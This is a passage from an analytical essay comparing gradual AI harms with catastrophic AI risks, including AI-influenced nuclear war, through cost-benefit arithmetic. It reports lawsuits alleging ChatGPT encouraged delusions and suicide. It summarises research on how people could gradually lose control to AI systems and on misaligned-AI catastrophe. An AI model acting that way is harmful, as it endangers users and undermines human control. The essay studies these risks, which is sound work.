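Nieman Lab cites a figure of $187 million spent to promote AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterm elections, more than 3,000 times as much as in 2024. That implies a 2024 total of only about $60,000, so almost any serious use of AI would have produced a huge increase. Fortune reports that some campaigns used AI in place of stock footage, while one fabricated a monologue by a Senate candidate in Texas. The spending total includes both uses, though only the second is clearly deceptive.

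Experiments provide better evidence that AI can influence voters. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with language models. The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. But the participants had agreed to these conversations, whereas voters can ignore a chatbot or an advertisement. The effect on actual elections is still unknown.

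### Mental health and dependence

Eight American states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June. According to Tech Policy Press, they allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. The complaints say the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI, which also faces more than a dozen private lawsuits, says it has strong protections for young users.

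These are allegations, but a court can examine what a chatbot wrote to a particular person and what happened afterwards, which could establish serious harm in that case. Such a finding would not show whether chatbots have increased the total number of suicides, because they may also have helped some people to seek treatment.

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million users, that was about 1.2 million people a week. Many of them would have been in distress without ChatGPT, so the figure is a count of people a bad response could hurt and doesn't measure harm ChatGPT has caused.

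The best-known controlled study of dependence on chatbots is *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, by Cathy Fang and colleagues (2025). The researchers assigned 981 people to use a chatbot for four weeks, either by text or with one of two kinds of voice, and to have personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations with it. People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and socialized less with other people.

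Fang and her colleagues randomly assigned each participant a type of chatbot and conversation, but participants decided how much time to spend using the chatbot. Loneliness could therefore have caused the heavy use, or each could have made the other worse. The study also had no group without a chatbot. It is a good reason to worry about heavy users, but it does not show that heavy use made them lonely.

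### Concentration of power

Economic concentration is easier to measure than political power. El Louadi cites Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, for the claim that four companies control 90% of the computing power used for AI. Economists often measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage share of a market and adding up the results. If the four companies had equal shares, they would contribute:

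4 × 22.5² = 2,025.

Unequal shares would give a higher number. American competition authorities consider a market highly concentrated above 1,800, so if the 90% is right, computing power is well above that threshold. The meaning of "control" is less clear, because a company can own chips and rent them to its competitors.

Labour's share of output is the portion of what businesses produce that goes to workers. In the American nonfarm business sector it fell to 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947, according to Black Enterprise. This supports the worry that owners are gaining at workers' expense. But the share had already fallen a long way before ChatGPT existed, and no study described here separates AI's contribution from other causes.

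Evidence about political power is mostly indirect. AI companies help to fund RAISE US, which is run by the former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo. She told Chalfant that senators, governors and chief executives regularly call her to ask what to do about AI and jobs. This is evidence of access, but demonstrating influence would require finding a decision that politicians would have made differently without that access.

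### Lasting damage and benefits

A graduate who misses the first few years of a career may not catch up, even if companies start hiring young people again. Goldman Sachs found, in data going back to 1979, that workers displaced by earlier technologies had slower income growth and a higher risk of further unemployment for a long time. AI could also harm whole professions. *Three Essays on Artificial Intelligence and Work in the U.S.* (2026), a RAND dissertation, describes how AI at hospitals takes over the simple cases that new medical coders used to learn from. The hospitals may then need more experts while training fewer of them.

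A chatbot company can correct a wrong answer about voting within minutes, but the correction will not help someone who has already missed the election. Dependence on a chatbot may be treatable, but a death is irreversible. Concentrated economic power could become harder to undo over time, because companies that have it can use their money to resist new rules.

The same uses of AI can also bring large benefits. In the payroll data, employment of workers over 40 grew faster in occupations where AI mostly assists people. Some companies in Anthropic's interviews gave employees broader work with more responsibility. In a trial by Michael Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth (2025), 210 adults with mental health problems either used a chatbot designed for therapy or went on a waiting list. Symptoms of depression fell more among those who used the chatbot. Clinicians supervised that chatbot, so the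 result doesn't show that ordinary chatbots are safe for the same people.

AI often benefits different people from the ones it harms. It may make an experienced lawyer more productive while a contractor abroad loses work. Even if the total benefit is larger than the total harm, the contractor is worse off unless somebody compensates them.

### How certain are these harms?

Chatbots already give voters wrong information, and employment of young Americans in occupations exposed to AI has fallen at a large group of firms. It is uncertain how much of that fall AI caused, and how much AI affects elections or mental health across the population. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, thinks the evidence that AI affects entry-level jobs is growing, but he has seen no convincing evidence that it affects pay.

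Doug Elmendorf, a former director of the Congressional Budget Office, told the Harvard Gazette that AI's effects on jobs so far have "very little predictive power" for the next five to 15 years. In one scenario that he and two colleagues studied, AI keeps about 3 million Americans out of work at any given time. For comparison, researchers estimate that the United States lost 1.5 to 2 million jobs to competition from Chinese imports between 2000 and 2007. Elmendorf expects significant job losses over the next couple of decades, but thinks most of the people affected will find new work.

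The strongest claims about gradual harms therefore treat large effects that have not happened yet as if they were as certain as the small effects already measured. An argument for putting these harms first because they are certain can include only those with good evidence, which look modest at the national level so far. Including millions of future job losses makes the argument much stronger, but it then depends on a forecast, as the argument for preventing nuclear war does.

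## Could gradual harms add up to a catastrophe?

Some researchers argue that gradual social harms from AI could end in catastrophe, though people who compare these harms with nuclear war usually treat them as steady damage. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that many small AI harms could weaken society until a shock brings it down. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control of their economies, cultures and governments without any shock.

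Both papers are about existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or a decline from which humanity could never recover. This threshold is higher than the usual ones for a catastrophe, so a disaster that killed a billion people would not meet it if the survivors could rebuild.

### How small disruptions could accumulate

Kasirzadeh calls the familiar kind of AI catastrophe "decisive", in which a single abrupt event, usually caused by a superintelligent AI, ends or permanently cripples civilisation. Accumulative risk comes from smaller disruptions that build up and wear away society's ability to recover, until a triggering event causes a collapse.

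The process starts with local disturbances, such as an error in an automated trading system. These spread through the links between markets, governments and armed forces, and some grow as other systems act on the faulty results. Each disturbance leaves society less able to absorb the next. Beyond some threshold, even a modest shock can set off failures throughout society.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Forgeries have made public debate almost impossible, surveillance discourages dissent, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts power on three continents. Markets crash and riots spread. Governments that few people trust cannot organise a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

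The trigger in this story is very large. Blackouts on three continents would be a disaster even for a healthy society, so it is hard to tell how much the earlier harms contribute. A simple model makes their role clearer. The numbers are only an illustration. Suppose damage to society runs from 0 to 100. AI adds some damage each year, and society repairs part of what is there, but it gets worse at repairs as the damage grows:

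yearly repair = 0.2 × damage × (1 − damage ÷ 100)

| New damage each year | Damage settles at | Collapse begins above | Sudden shock needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 | 20 | 80 | 60 |
| 4.8 | 40 | 60 | 20 |
| More than 5 | Never settles | No threshold | None |

Raising the yearly damage by half, from 3.2 to 4.8, cuts the shock needed for a collapse by two-thirds. Above 5, repairs can never keep up. But these results depend on the assumption that damage weakens society's ability to repair itself. If society always repaired 20% of the damage each year, damage of 4.8 a year would level off at a total of 24, and society would recover from any shock. So the hypothesis needs evidence that AI harms both accumulate and weaken recovery.

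Kasirzadeh considers the objection that many civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that today's world is much more connected, and gives COVID-19 as an example of a local crisis that quickly became global. But the example also partly supports the objection, because the pandemic reached almost every country and the world economy still recovered. The connections that spread the disease also helped spread vaccines. She acknowledges that researchers still need to model these feedbacks and check the models against historical data.

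*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) uses the term more narrowly, for harm that builds up over repeated conversations as a chatbot's answers affect what a person says next. This could be serious for that person, but it is far smaller in scale than a collapse of civilisation.

### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues don't need a collapse for their argument, which has five main steps:

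1. Economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they need people's work and cooperation.
2. AI can remove that need.
3. People then lose influence over these systems.
4. Losing influence over one system makes it harder to keep influence over the others.
5. People cannot reverse the process.

The first step is easiest to see in the economy. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American output, and according to Kulveit and colleagues, labour's share has been around 60% for more than a century. So companies mostly sell to people and mostly need people to produce what they sell. States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Even a dictator depends on police officers who could refuse an order. Cultures have depended on people too, because a belief that destroyed the community holding it usually disappeared with that community.

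The best evidence for this step comes from "rentier states", which rely largely on income from oil or similar sources. Their governments need less tax from ordinary people and can use the income to keep the army and the elite loyal, so they tend to be less responsive to citizens. In South Korea and Taiwan, by contrast, governments that needed educated workers invested in schools, and Kulveit and colleagues think this helped bring about democracy two generations later.

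Democracy doesn't depend only on a government's need for its people, however. Norway was already a democracy when it found large amounts of oil in 1969, and it has remained one, so good institutions may survive a change in where the state gets its money. But Norway still needs its people to work and pay taxes, and there is no example yet of a government that needs neither.

### Whether AI removes the need

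Earlier machines took over particular tasks and left people to do the rest. A calculator does arithmetic, but somebody still has to decide what to calculate. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to eventually do both. Companies that insisted on human decisions would then lose business to faster and cheaper competitors. People would also have less reason to learn skills they expected AI to take over, which would make people even easier to replace.

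The change could begin before AI works independently. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people working with AI assistants may first outcompete people working alone. If the assistants influence the values expressed in that work, the economy and culture could start to drift while people still appear to be doing the jobs.

Employment data do not show anything close to this yet, so the second step is a forecast about future AI, though it has become easier to believe as AI has improved.

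In *Why do we need social singularity?*, an August 2026 critique of both papers, the philosopher Petr Jedlička doubts that AI will spread in the same way everywhere. The European Union has stronger protections for workers than the United States, and China's Communist Party has tighter control over companies. Kulveit and colleagues partly anticipate this point. They worry that countries that hold back will fall behind, so the most powerful economies will end up where people have the least influence. That would put pressure on cautious countries, but they might not all give in. The case that disempowerment would be global is therefore weaker than the case that it could happen somewhere.

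### Who would lose power

An online essay, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, accepts that most people might lose their wages and much of their political influence, but questions whether everyone would. It argues that if AI did all the work, the income would go to the AI's owners, who by default are people. Governments could tax any income that AI systems earned for themselves and give it to citizens. AI might produce most films and books, but people with money would still choose which ones to pay for. Presidents and company directors would keep their formal powers. The likely result, on this view, would be a small, very powerful elite.

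Much of the disagreement is about alignment, the problem of making an AI do what people want. The essay argues that leaders with truthful, well-aligned AI advisers would learn that they were about to lose control and would have every reason to prevent it. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, argued in an interview with 80,000 Hours that people could lose control even if researchers solved alignment. An AI might faithfully serve a company or ministry whose interests no longer matched those of the people nominally in charge.

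Kulveit defended the argument in the discussion below the essay. Owners keep their property only as long as the state protects it, so a population living on investments would depend heavily on the state. People can also keep formal power but lose actual control. Britain still collects taxes in the king's name, but the king no longer decides what they are or how to spend them. Culture influences what people want to buy, so whoever produces culture also influences the demand for it.

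Another participant objected that British kings did not lose their power quietly. Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I, and James II lost his throne in 1688. That history looks more like a series of power seizures than a gradual drift. It is still a useful example of rulers who never regained their power, but it doesn't show that a ruling group would lose power gradually without resisting.

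The essay's author also tried to make the best case for the other side, in which people prefer AI that flatters them, so companies stop offering AI that tells unwelcome truths, and eventually even their own managers have no honest adviser. The author found this more convincing than expected but still unlikely. The author guessed that all humans losing power even though alignment had been solved was about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

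This objection seems strong against the claim that all humans would lose power. It is much less reassuring for the majority, who would lose their influence either way. A permanent dictatorship by a few hundred owners and officials could also be an existential catastrophe under many definitions, even though people would still rule.

### Whether the losses would spread

Kulveit and colleagues do not expect states, markets and culture to keep each other in check. Tobacco companies spent decades using their profits to influence public opinion and the law. Companies that profit from replacing workers could do the same, and the resulting policies could make them even richer.

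Some remedies could make people more dependent on the government. If AI takes most jobs, the government could pay everyone an income from taxes on AI companies. People could then afford food and housing, but they would rely on the government for income, and it would no longer need their taxes. Duvenaud expects many citizens in this position to become something like full-time activists, because campaigning for a larger payment would be their main way to get ahead.

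The same links could also protect people. Voters can tax a company, and customers can boycott it. Jedlička mainly criticises both papers for leaving out this kind of feedback and describing societies that slide towards disaster without serious opposition. English textile workers smashed machinery in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023 American screenwriters went on strike partly over AI. The people whose jobs AI threatens now are often skilled professionals, who may be better at organising.

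According to Jedlička, the scenarios need social mechanisms, meaning recurring processes through which people's actions change what a technology does. One is the self-fulfilling prophecy. If customers believe a bank is about to fail, their withdrawals can make it fail even if its finances were sound. A widespread belief that AI is about to take control could also have large effects before any such AI exists, though the belief might prevent the outcome instead of causing it. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which people's reactions to expected AI become strong enough to change its development.

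He exaggerates when he says that the papers consider only feedback that makes matters worse. Kasirzadeh's diagram of accumulative risk includes temporary recoveries, and she asks how to detect the point at which stabilising feedback can no longer contain a crisis. But his criticism does apply to her 2040 scenario, in which no government, union or protest movement manages to stop anything.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could make revolt harder by helping security forces predict unrest and stop it early, and that automated forces would not refuse orders. A government that no longer needed workers would also lose less from a strike. The historical examples cannot settle whether revolt would work, because factory owners in 1811 still needed people to run the new machines, though the Luddites lost anyway.

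Timing matters because people have the most bargaining power before AI replaces them, when the harm is hardest to see. The essay argues that a gradual problem gives people time to understand it and respond, perhaps with AI's help. That is a good reason to expect some correction, but a weaker one if each year's losses make the next year's correction harder.

Jedlička accepts that decline could continue for a long time before a sudden revolt, and that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order. His argument is a reason to think uninterrupted disempowerment is less likely, but a violent struggle over AI inside a nuclear-armed state could itself be dangerous.

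### How the evidence compares

The weapons in the nuclear scenario already exist, and researchers can study past false alarms and test how well AI can hack. The main uncertainty is whether a particular chain of events will happen. That chain could happen with today's technology and would need to happen only once.

Assessing the risk of gradual disempowerment requires forecasting how capable AI will become, how institutions will respond over decades, and whether people could later regain control. The hardest part is establishing that a loss of control would be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes losing influence from losing every realistic way to restore it, and points out that depending on AI does not necessarily lead to either. For example, a city depends completely on electricity, but its voters can still change who runs the city.

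Rising incomes would be poor evidence against the thesis, because Kulveit and colleagues describe a future in which people grow richer while their share of economic power shrinks. They suggest tracking how many major corporate decisions AI makes, how much popular culture it produces, how much it contributes to lawmaking, and whether elections still change policy. Nobody has established what level of any of these would be dangerous. The fall in labour's share of American output fits the thesis, but it began long before ChatGPT.

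Few probability estimates exist, and they disagree widely. Kulveit and colleagues quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 saw a 50% chance that humanity would gradually give up control to AI in a way that led to extinction. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* considers such outcomes much less likely than other AI disasters, at least if alignment works. Both are individual judgments, whereas the nuclear surveys collected judgments from more than a hundred people who answered the same precisely worded question.

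Kasirzadeh also allows for a weaker version of her hypothesis, in which gradual harms cause a catastrophe that people could recover from. This version is easier to support because it doesn't require showing that the damage would be permanent.

### How gradual harm could worsen a nuclear crisis

Gradual harms could also contribute to a catastrophe without causing one by themselves. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, treat existing AI harms as risk factors, which make some other disaster more likely or harder to deal with. They argue that polarisation makes politicians less willing to compromise, that distrust of governments weakens the response to emergencies, and that rivalry over AI could make a nuclear first strike more likely.

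In one hypothetical crisis in the early 2030s, an American and a Chinese warship collide near Taiwan, and dozens of sailors die. A forged video appears to show the Chinese crew shooting survivors. The Pentagon says the video is fake, but after years of forgeries and official mistakes, many Americans assume a cover-up. Members of Congress demand retaliation.

China's leader sends a deliberately vague message that offers both sides a way to withdraw. The State Department has used AI for most of its routine analysis for years, so few of its younger officials have learnt to interpret such messages themselves. The AI's summary presents the offer as a refusal. The president's advisers have rarely seen the system make a mistake, so they do not check the original. The president orders strikes on Chinese radars and command posts, some of which also serve China's nuclear forces. Chinese leaders fear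 that a nuclear attack is next and prepare to launch.

AI has not entered any launch system in this story, and people have made every decision. The evidence for each link varies:

| Link | Existing evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Forgeries lead people to doubt true statements | Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen describe people dismissing genuine evidence as fake | A measurement of the effect during an international crisis |
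| Use of AI leaves fewer trained experts | Hospital AI takes over the simple cases that new medical coders learnt from | Studies of diplomats and intelligence analysts |
| Advisers accept a wrong summary | Volunteers in a flight simulation followed a computer's wrong advice | Tests with senior officials and current AI |
| Distrust and polarisation make it harder to back down | Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue for an effect on ordinary politics | Evidence that they change leaders' decisions in a crisis |
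| Strikes on shared systems look like preparation for nuclear war | Specialists have analysed how this could happen | A case in which it led to nuclear use |

The third link has the best experimental support. The first could raise or lower the risk, because people who distrust every video might also ignore a forged one. Forged messages have alarmed Pakistani leaders twice, but neither case led to the use of force. Leaders can also negotiate in secret, as the American and Soviet governments did during the Cuban missile crisis, which reduces the effect of public anger. An AI might also catch a mistake that a tired official would miss.

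Nobody has measured the combined effect of gradual harms, but even a small one could matter. The median specialist in the 2024 survey put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045 at 5%. If gradual harms raised that chance by a tenth, it would be 5.5%. That increase is about as large as the reduction the specialists expected from limits on AI in nuclear command and control.

Researchers could test parts of the example with war games. They could give groups of former officials the same crisis, but vary whether the AI's summary contains an error and whether the public believes the government. If groups with the faulty summary escalated more often even when they could read the original message, that would be much better evidence for the third link than the flight simulation is. Varying public trust would show whether it affects these decisions.

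## How should a rare catastrophe be weighed against steady harm?

Nobody can measure the chance of an AI-caused nuclear war, and economists cannot yet separate most of AI's effect on jobs from the effects of other causes. Governments still have to divide money, staff and legislative time between the two problems.

People who put the catastrophe first argue that a large nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people, so even a small chance of one means many deaths on average. They add that nobody could undo such a war, whereas a government that handles unemployment badly can try another policy the following year.

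People who put gradual harms first answer that these harms are already happening. Researchers can measure some of them, and lawyers can name some of the victims. Governments can also test remedies. For example, a state could offer retraining to half of the laid-off workers who apply for it and compare the two groups' earnings two years later. Nobody can run a similar trial of ways to prevent nuclear war. If two countries set up a hotline and stay at peace for the next ten years, they might have done so without it.

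### The expected loss

An expected loss is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. Suppose AI adds 0.01% to the yearly chance of a war that kills 100 million people:

0.0001 × 100,000,000 = 10,000 expected deaths a year.

The result changes in step with the probability:

| Added yearly probability | Odds | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 in 100 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.01% | 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 |
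| 0.0001% | 1 in a million | 100 |

About 41,000 people a year die on American roads, according to Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* The same war could therefore be a problem 24 times as large as road deaths, or 1/400 as large.

The median estimates in the 2024 survey of specialists and superforecasters imply a 0.05% to 0.25% chance of nuclear war from any cause each year. If AI were responsible for a tenth of that risk, its share would be 0.005% to 0.025% a year, which is near the middle row. But the tenth is a guess, and the survey's threshold was 10 million deaths rather than 100 million. The true figure could easily be ten times higher or lower.

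The average also does not show whether the deaths would come steadily or all at once. With an added risk of 0.01% a year, a politician who ignored it for a 30-year career would have a 99.7% chance that the war would not happen in that time. The calculation treats one war that kills 100 million people as no worse than 10,000 deaths a year for 10,000 years. The war may well be worse, because it would also destroy the hospitals, governments and harvests that the survivors needed.

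### Comparing deaths with lost work and trust

Most gradual harms do not kill anyone, so comparing them with a war requires a common unit. U.S. government agencies use the value of a statistical life, which they derive from what people will pay to avoid small risks. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to lower their risk of death by 1 in 10,000, together they would pay $10 million to save one life on average, which is about the figure agencies use.

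At $10 million a life, 10,000 expected deaths a year are equivalent to losing $100 billion a year. The table shows how likely the war would have to be for its expected loss to equal the loss from the scenario in which AI keeps 3 million Americans out of work at any given time. The values for a year of lost work are illustrative.

| Value of one lost year of work | Loss per year | Added yearly chance of war that gives an equal loss |
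|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | $60 billion | 0.006% |
| $50,000 | $150 billion | 0.015% |
| $100,000 | $300 billion | 0.03% |

Someone who counts only lost income, and subtracts the value of whatever people do instead, might choose the lowest figure, while someone who also counts damaged health, careers and self-respect might choose the highest. This choice changes the break-even probability by a factor of five, but it matters much less than the uncertainty about the war.

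Trust and autonomy are harder to value because there is no wage to measure them by. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define a catastrophe as 100 million deaths or something of comparable moral weight, which leaves open what counts as comparable. A person who thinks that a permanent loss of political influence is as bad as 100 million deaths should count gradual disempowerment as a catastrophe, as they would nuclear war. Weighing the two would then also require a probability for disempowerment, and the existing estimates are even less reliable than those for nuclear war.

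Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) tried to put both kinds of harm on one scale in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. In late 2025 they asked 272 experts to rate 24 AI risks over the next five years. The experts answered in several rounds and could revise their ratings after seeing each other's reasons. An outcome counted as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or did civilisation-scale damage to something intangible, such as democracy.

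The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome if governments and companies took no further precautions. With practical safeguards, five stayed above 10%. Those five included weapons and cyberattacks, but also inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power.

The scale equates harms that may not be equally severe, which affects the whole comparison. At $10 million a life, a million deaths are a loss of $10 trillion, a hundred times the financial threshold. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest that lasting authoritarian rule might be closer to 100 million deaths than to one million. Their results show that experts take both kinds of harm seriously, but not which kind is worse.

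### How small a risk can be ignored?

The philosopher Huw Price thinks that people who dismiss catastrophic risks often overlook a basic rule of safety: the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Price wrote *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) in response to an editorial in the journal *Nature* that dismissed talk of an AI doomsday, but the rule applies to any danger.

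Someone who wants to set aside a risk to billions of people needs much stronger evidence than someone who wants to investigate it, because wrongly dismissing the risk could do far more harm than investigating it needlessly. Emergency doctors examine many people with chest pain who turn out to be healthy for the same reason: missing a heart attack is much worse than spending an hour on a healthy patient.

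Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. For a technology that could threaten our species, Price suggests the airlines' safety record, roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on the risk.

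The rule is convincing as a guide to what to investigate, because investigations are cheap. Suppose a review of nuclear command software costs $10 million. If preventing a death is worth $10 million, the review is worth its cost if it prevents one expected death. If AI adds 10,000 expected deaths a year, the review would have to lower that added risk by one part in 10,000 for one year. If AI adds 100, it would have to lower the risk by 1%. The same reasoning does not justify every expensive measure, since one that costs $100 billion would have to prevent 10,000 expected deaths.

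Critics of this reasoning point to a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging. A stranger demands your wallet and threatens to cause enormous harm by magic if you refuse. However little you believe him, he can always make the threat larger, until handing over the wallet has the better expected value. Price considers this a reasonable objection, but answers that people have to judge the expertise of whoever raises the alarm, and that the probabilities claimed for AI disasters are far from tiny.

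Another way to deal with the mugger is to treat every probability below some cut-off as zero, but the result then depends on how people divide up the risk. With a cut-off of 1 in 100,000, they could ignore a danger of one in a million a year, but not the same danger over a century, when it adds up to about 1 in 10,000. An analyst could also split a launch by intrusion into a dozen routes and dismiss each one, even if the total was above the cut-off. A fair test would add up all the routes over the whole period that a decision affects. By that test, the expert estimates for nuclear war are much too high to ignore. The danger of an AI breaking in and firing the missiles might fall below the cut-off on its own, but there are other dangers to add to it.

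### How much would be worth spending?

Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more to prevent catastrophes, even if it gives no weight to future generations. They describe a package of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters that would cost the United States less than $400 billion over a decade. They assume it would lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points, which would save about 181,500 American lives on average. They value each life at $7 million, the low end of the Department of Transportation's range. Even after they discount the total heavily because the benefit might come only after ten years, the benefit is worth $646 billion.

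The 0.1-point effect they assume is a judgment. The package would break even at about 0.06 points, so it would fail this test if the effect were half as large. They consider 0.5 points a better estimate, which would make the package an excellent investment.

The nuclear part of the package depends much less on this judgment, because it would probably cost no more than $10 billion. Its measures include keeping AI out of nuclear command and taking American silo missiles off launch-on-warning alert. By the same arithmetic, they would justify their cost if they lowered the risk over the decade by about 1 in 65,000. Shulman and Thornley assume that a full-scale nuclear war would kill 5 billion people, which is at the high end of the estimates. If it killed a tenth as many people, both in the United States and elsewhere, the required reduction would be about 1 in 6,500, which still seems modest.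 Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that experts disagree about how well such measures work.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) reached much larger sums for a different danger, human extinction caused by AI. He explains that a person whose life is worth $10 million should be willing to pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death. That is more than a year of American economic output per person. He also points out that during the COVID-19 pandemic the United States gave up about 4% of its output in response to a disease with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

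Jones's main case assumes a 1% risk of extinction ten years from now. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's output would remove half of the removable part. Under these assumptions, the United States should spend 15.8% of its output on safety every year for a decade. Jones then ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of output, but it was zero in 33.1% of the simulations. Gilson (2026) reports Jones's conclusion that the United States should spend at least 1% of its output, or more than $310 billion a year.

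The zeros come from a simple condition. Spending is worthwhile only if the following product is greater than 1:

share of the removable risk that one year's output would eliminate × number of years × value of the removable risk, in years of output.

In the main case, the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If the risk of extinction is 0.1% instead of 1%, the product falls to 0.3 and the country should spend nothing. If the risk is still 1% but the money works only a fifth as well, the product falls to 0.6 and the country should again spend nothing.

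Applying this model directly to nuclear war can lead to the strange conclusion that nothing should be spent on preventing it. An added yearly risk of 0.01% of a war that kills 100 million people would give the average person in the world about a 1 in 80,000 chance of dying in it over a decade, which is one-eightieth of the risk at which Jones would already spend nothing. But his model assumes that removing half of the removable risk costs about $31 trillion, while leaving an automatic launch function out of a command system might cost almost nothing. A small danger with a cheap remedy can deserve action before a larger danger that nobody knows how to reduce.

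### Preparing without a probability

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject calculations of this kind for AI. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they point out that forecasters of an AI catastrophe have neither similar past events to study nor a precise model to calculate from. A car insurer has records of past accidents, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the deck. Forecasters may not even know whether a policy would help. For example, requiring a licence for powerful models could keep them from some criminals but leave a few companies in control of the technology.

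Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if further research could show that it had been zero all along. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave an asteroid about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and later measurements settled the question. Narayanan and Kapoor think the danger that an AI with the wrong goals will destroy humanity is speculative, but the danger of nuclear war is not. They also think that if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology, unemployment, inequality and the erosion of trust are far more important than the speculative dangers.

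They also exclude military AI from their analysis, so their argument is a poor reason to dismiss the whole subject of AI and nuclear weapons. It applies much better to an AI that decides by itself to start a war than to an officer who believes a false alarm.

They recommend resilience as an alternative to predicting catastrophes, which means preparing society to limit the damage from shocks nobody can foresee. When malicious programs began to spread across the internet, for example, companies paid researchers to report flaws, tested software automatically and distributed repairs faster, rather than stopping people from using computers.

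Nuclear command already has some resilience of this kind. Officers recognised the false alarms of 1980 by checking the sensors, without needing to know beforehand how likely a chip was to fail. Resilience could do much less after a large launch, although food reserves and plans for sharing them might save many people from famine. Most of the useful preparation for nuclear war has to work before a launch, so it is much like prevention.

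The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects the distinction between speculative and other risks. Skilled forecasters have disagreed by a factor of ten about the yearly risk of dying in a nuclear war, but no one has a precise model of how AI erodes social trust either, and Narayanan and Kapoor take that harm seriously. If the lack of a model were a reason to disregard the danger of nuclear war, it would also be a reason to disregard the erosion of trust.

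This is a strong objection to treating only some risks as unmeasurable. It is a weaker objection to the advice about resilience, because a measure that works under many assumptions is most valuable when nobody knows which assumption is right. The practical difficulty is getting governments to act. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published in 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the American government has done little to build resilience, which requires money, legislation and cooperation between many agencies.

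### Precaution and its costs

A precautionary approach holds back a technology that might cause a catastrophe until someone shows that it is safe. Michael Vermeer of RAND argues in Scientific American that shutting AI down makes sense only if people care little about its benefits. In nuclear early-warning systems, a ban on AI could increase the danger it is meant to reduce, because it would also rule out software that might catch a faulty sensor.

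Narayanan and Kapoor add that a restriction needs a stronger justification when it is based on expected harm and limits people who have done nothing wrong. The American government once restricted exports of encryption software because it feared criminals would use it. It later dropped these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

This objection is weak when a government restricts only itself. A ban on automated launch would not take any product away from the public or limit any citizen's freedom. So it is consistent to support strict precaution for launch decisions and oppose it for chatbots.

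### Victims with names

Some people would give priority to identifiable victims. If a chatbot encouraged a particular teenager to commit suicide, the family has a claim on the company that people represented only by a statistical average do not have.

The main objection is that the people who would die in a nuclear war are particular people too, even though nobody can list them in advance. Suppose a safety measure lowers the yearly risk of death by 1 in 100,000 for everyone in a city of a million people. It saves ten lives a year on average, but the people it saves never find out. Many victims of gradual harms are just as anonymous. Payroll records show that some firms employ fewer young people, but not which applicants would have got a job without AI. Knowing who was harmed is a good reason to compensate them, but it does little to justify preventing one kind of future harm instead of another.

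### What the next dollar or law should do

Agreeing that nuclear war is the worse danger would not settle whether the next dollar should go towards preventing it. Saeri and colleagues cite an international standard that advises organisations to divide their effort in proportion to expected harm. Dividing effort this way can waste money, because the size of a problem does not show how much extra spending would reduce it.

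Suppose a nuclear danger causes 10,000 expected deaths a year and a gradual harm causes 1,000. Another $100 million could either reduce the nuclear danger by 0.1%, saving ten lives a year, or reduce the gradual harm by 5%, saving 50. The money would save more lives if spent on the gradual harm, although the nuclear danger is ten times larger. If somebody then found a neglected nuclear safeguard that cost the same and reduced the danger by 1%, it would save 100 lives a year and should come first. Once the government had paid for it, the gradual harm might again be the better place for the next $100 million.

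This approach depends on knowing what each programme achieves, which is easiest to establish for gradual harms. A government that funded only programmes tested in controlled trials would never pay to prevent a nuclear war. The approach also works badly for projects that succeed only as a whole, since a half-finished arms control treaty may be worth nothing.

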